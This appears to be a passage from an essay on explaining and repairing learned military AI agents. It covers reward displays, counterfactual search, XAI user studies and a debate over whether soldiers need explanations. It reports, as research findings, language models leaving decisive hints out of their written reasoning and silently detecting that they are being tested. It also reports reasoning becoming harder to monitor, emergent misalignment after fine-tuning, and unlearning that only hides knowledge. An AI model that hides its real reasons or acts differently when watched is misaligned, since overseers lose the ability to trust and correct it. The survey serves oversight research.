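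When an agent has learned from reward, its behaviour can't be traced to an example. The nearest equivalent is the part of the reward that encouraged the behaviour. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a US Army-funded tool for examining agents trained in wargames, shows each part of the reward separately during a replay. A user might see that a unit abandoned its objective because fighting earned more points. An officer could then question the scoring, much as an officer at RAND could question a rule. Another feature represents an agent's policy as a set of states and transitions. Kitware says this feature was particularly useful for understanding failures, but reports no results from users.

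### What would have changed the decision?

Debrief explained a decision by changing the situation and rerunning the agent's own rules. Researchers can do the same with a network. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different action. In mathematical terms, a program looks for the situation x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x)

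where x is the real situation and π is the policy. Suppose the tiny network from the earlier example fires when the closeness is 0.6 and the permission signal is 0.4. Its output is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only the permission signal changes, the network holds fire once the signal falls to 0.25. If only the closeness changes, it holds fire once that falls to 0.1. An evaluator would learn that a weak permission signal is enough for this network, and that distance hardly affects it.

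A counterfactual search avoids two of Debrief's weaknesses. It shows how far a feature would have to change to alter the decision. It can also change several features at once, so it can find reasons that Debrief missed because either of two reasons alone was enough for the decision. Like Debrief, it uses the agent's real decision process, so it can't report a check that the agent doesn't make.

But Debrief worked with facts that meant something to a pilot, such as "identified as hostile". A search over a network's inputs may find that the agent would have turned right if the enemy's speed had been 3% higher and its heading two degrees different, which could be true but of no use to an officer. The search may also produce a situation that can't happen, such as an aircraft closing fast while flying away, unless someone specifies which combinations of inputs are possible.

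### Did explanations help the people who used them?

DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, largely in response to neural networks. Its teams ran many more user studies than the developers of rule-based agents had. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported in a 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for oversight.

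One of the programme's teams, at Oregon State University, studied a learned agent in a simple strategy game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 124 people without expertise in AI, divided into four groups. One group saw which parts of the map most affected the agent's choice, another saw how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both and the last saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This suggests that a display of rewards like Kitware's may not be enough alone. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the tiny VISTA study, though none of the participants had to decide whether an agent was fit for use.

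### Do a model's written reasons match the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation an officer would want. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how far that reasoning can be trusted. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so both usually left out something that had determined their answer.

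More recent evidence concerns whether models notice that they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model writing code had chances to do damage, such as deleting important files. It never wrote that it suspected a test, but the tool that turns internal activity into text found signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The tool can be wrong about any single case, but it found less suspicion when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, as it should if it is detecting something real.

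The problem seems to be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An evaluator reading a model's reasons for a nuclear strike in a wargame has good reason to worry if the model writes that the strike is acceptable because the war is only simulated. But because the model may not write out all its reasoning, the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the simulation made no difference.

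### Repairing one fault

A network uses the same numbers for many decisions, so a repair can easily affect behaviour that nobody meant to change.

The tiny network, for example, fires even at the most distant target when the permission signal is 1, because y is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If pilots object, a developer could change the constant from −0.5 to −1.1, so that y becomes −0.1 for that target and the network holds fire. But this also changes what counts as permission at the closest range, where the signal must now exceed 0.55 instead of 0.25.

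Retraining adjusts many numbers at once, and the side effects can be much stranger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code.

Model editing is meant to be more precise, changing only the weights most involved in a particular fact, but it can be too precise. Cohen, Biran and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often failed to update related facts. For example, if a planner edits a model to move a squadron to a base in another country, the model may still name the old country when asked which country the squadron is in. In Soar, a rule that works out the country from the base would update it automatically. Shone and Dunlap found that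 making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an edit is also hard to confine to a few.

A repair may also only appear to work. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models treated this way and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test would show only that the model no longer gave the right answers. Someone who deleted a rule from TacAir-Soar, by contrast, could search the rule base and confirm that it was gone.

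Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after retraining, which helped auditors find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models. Such a comparison could become a rough equivalent of the list of changed rules available to a TacAir-Soar tester. For now, it is usually safer to put an urgent correction outside the network, in a filter or a written part of the agent, where it can't alter anything else the network has learned.

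### Do soldiers need explanations, or only predictable behaviour?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) argues that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense overrate explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood thinks a soldier mainly needs to know when a system will work and when it won't. Soldiers can learn this through training without being able to explain the system's choices, just as a handler can work safely with a military animal whose mind they largely don't understand. Wood considers it more important that the person and the system have become a practised team.

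Wood accepts that explanations help the engineers who design a system and those who investigate its failures, but fears that explanations given to soldiers in the field could do harm by making a system seem more reliable than it is. The findings on written reasoning support this concern, since a model can give a fluent and sensible reason that had little to do with its choice. DARPA's studies also found that explanations take effort to interpret, which a pilot in a fight can't spare.

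The case for explanations is strongest when a system's past behavior is a poor guide to what it will do next. KataGo looked extremely reliable until someone found an unusual way to attack it, and GPT-5.2 acted with restraint in Payne's wargames until it faced a deadline. An agent that does the right thing for the wrong reason also becomes hard to predict when the situation changes, and this is where explanations made the most difference in the VISTA study.

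The comparison with animals also has a weakness, because learned agents can change much faster than animals do. A handler may work with the same dog for years, whereas developers of the X-62A's agents can retrain them and have them flying again within hours. A pilot who had learned to predict the old version would have to start again or rely on someone who could explain what had changed.

Wood seems right that a pilot flying beside a learned wingman needs predictability more than explanations. But an evaluator has to establish that the wingman is predictable before the pilot trusts it, and the evaluator has more time and more need to ask why it acts as it does. In a training exercise, the same officer may want an opponent that behaves as planned during the fight and an explanation at the debriefing when a trainee asks why the opponent turned away.
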